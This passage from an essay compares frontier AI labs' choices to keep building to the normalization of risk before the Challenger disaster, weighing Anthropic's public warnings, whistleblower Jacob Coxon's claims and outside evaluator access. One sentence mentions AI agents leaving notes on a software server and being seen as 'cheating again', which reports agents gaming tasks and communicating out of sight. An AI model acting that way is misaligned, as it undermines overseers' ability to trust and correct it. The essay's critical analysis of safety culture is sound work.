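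Whether the calculation is amoral depends on the reasons for continuing. Suppose a lab's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 10% if they continue, and 12% if they quit and leave the field to less careful rivals. Continuing would then reduce the danger, and they could sincerely call it a duty. But if they have overlooked that their presence speeds up everyone else, and this adds three percentage points to the risk, the true risk of continuing is 13% and they should quit. Nobody can tell from successful releases which estimate is right, and the people making the estimate have careers and fortunes that depend on the answer. Coxon also objected that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. The public is in a slightly better position than Challenger's crew, who were never told about the seals, but it still has little say.

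Knowing about the overall danger also does little to stop people from normalizing a particular anomaly. A researcher can fear superintelligence and still think that agents leaving notes on a software server are just cheating again. Barkett and colleagues similarly argue that awareness is not enough if the organization's structure stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

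The public warnings could also be partly for show. Barkett and colleagues note that talking about safety is part of some labs' commercial identity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was warning about a race Anthropic was winning while the company prepared to go public. Platformer reports that investors have called the talk of a slowdown an attempt to get regulation that protects the leading companies. If executives privately think the danger is small, their beliefs are closer to those of NASA's managers, and normalization becomes plausible again.

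Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of belief than essays. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon denied the warning was a "marketing stunt" and had left two months before stock options were due to vest. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and by November the company had begun working with some. Amodei has also proposed legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

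Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That decision would depend on what the company's leaders believe, and NASA's managers sincerely believed that Challenger was ready to fly.
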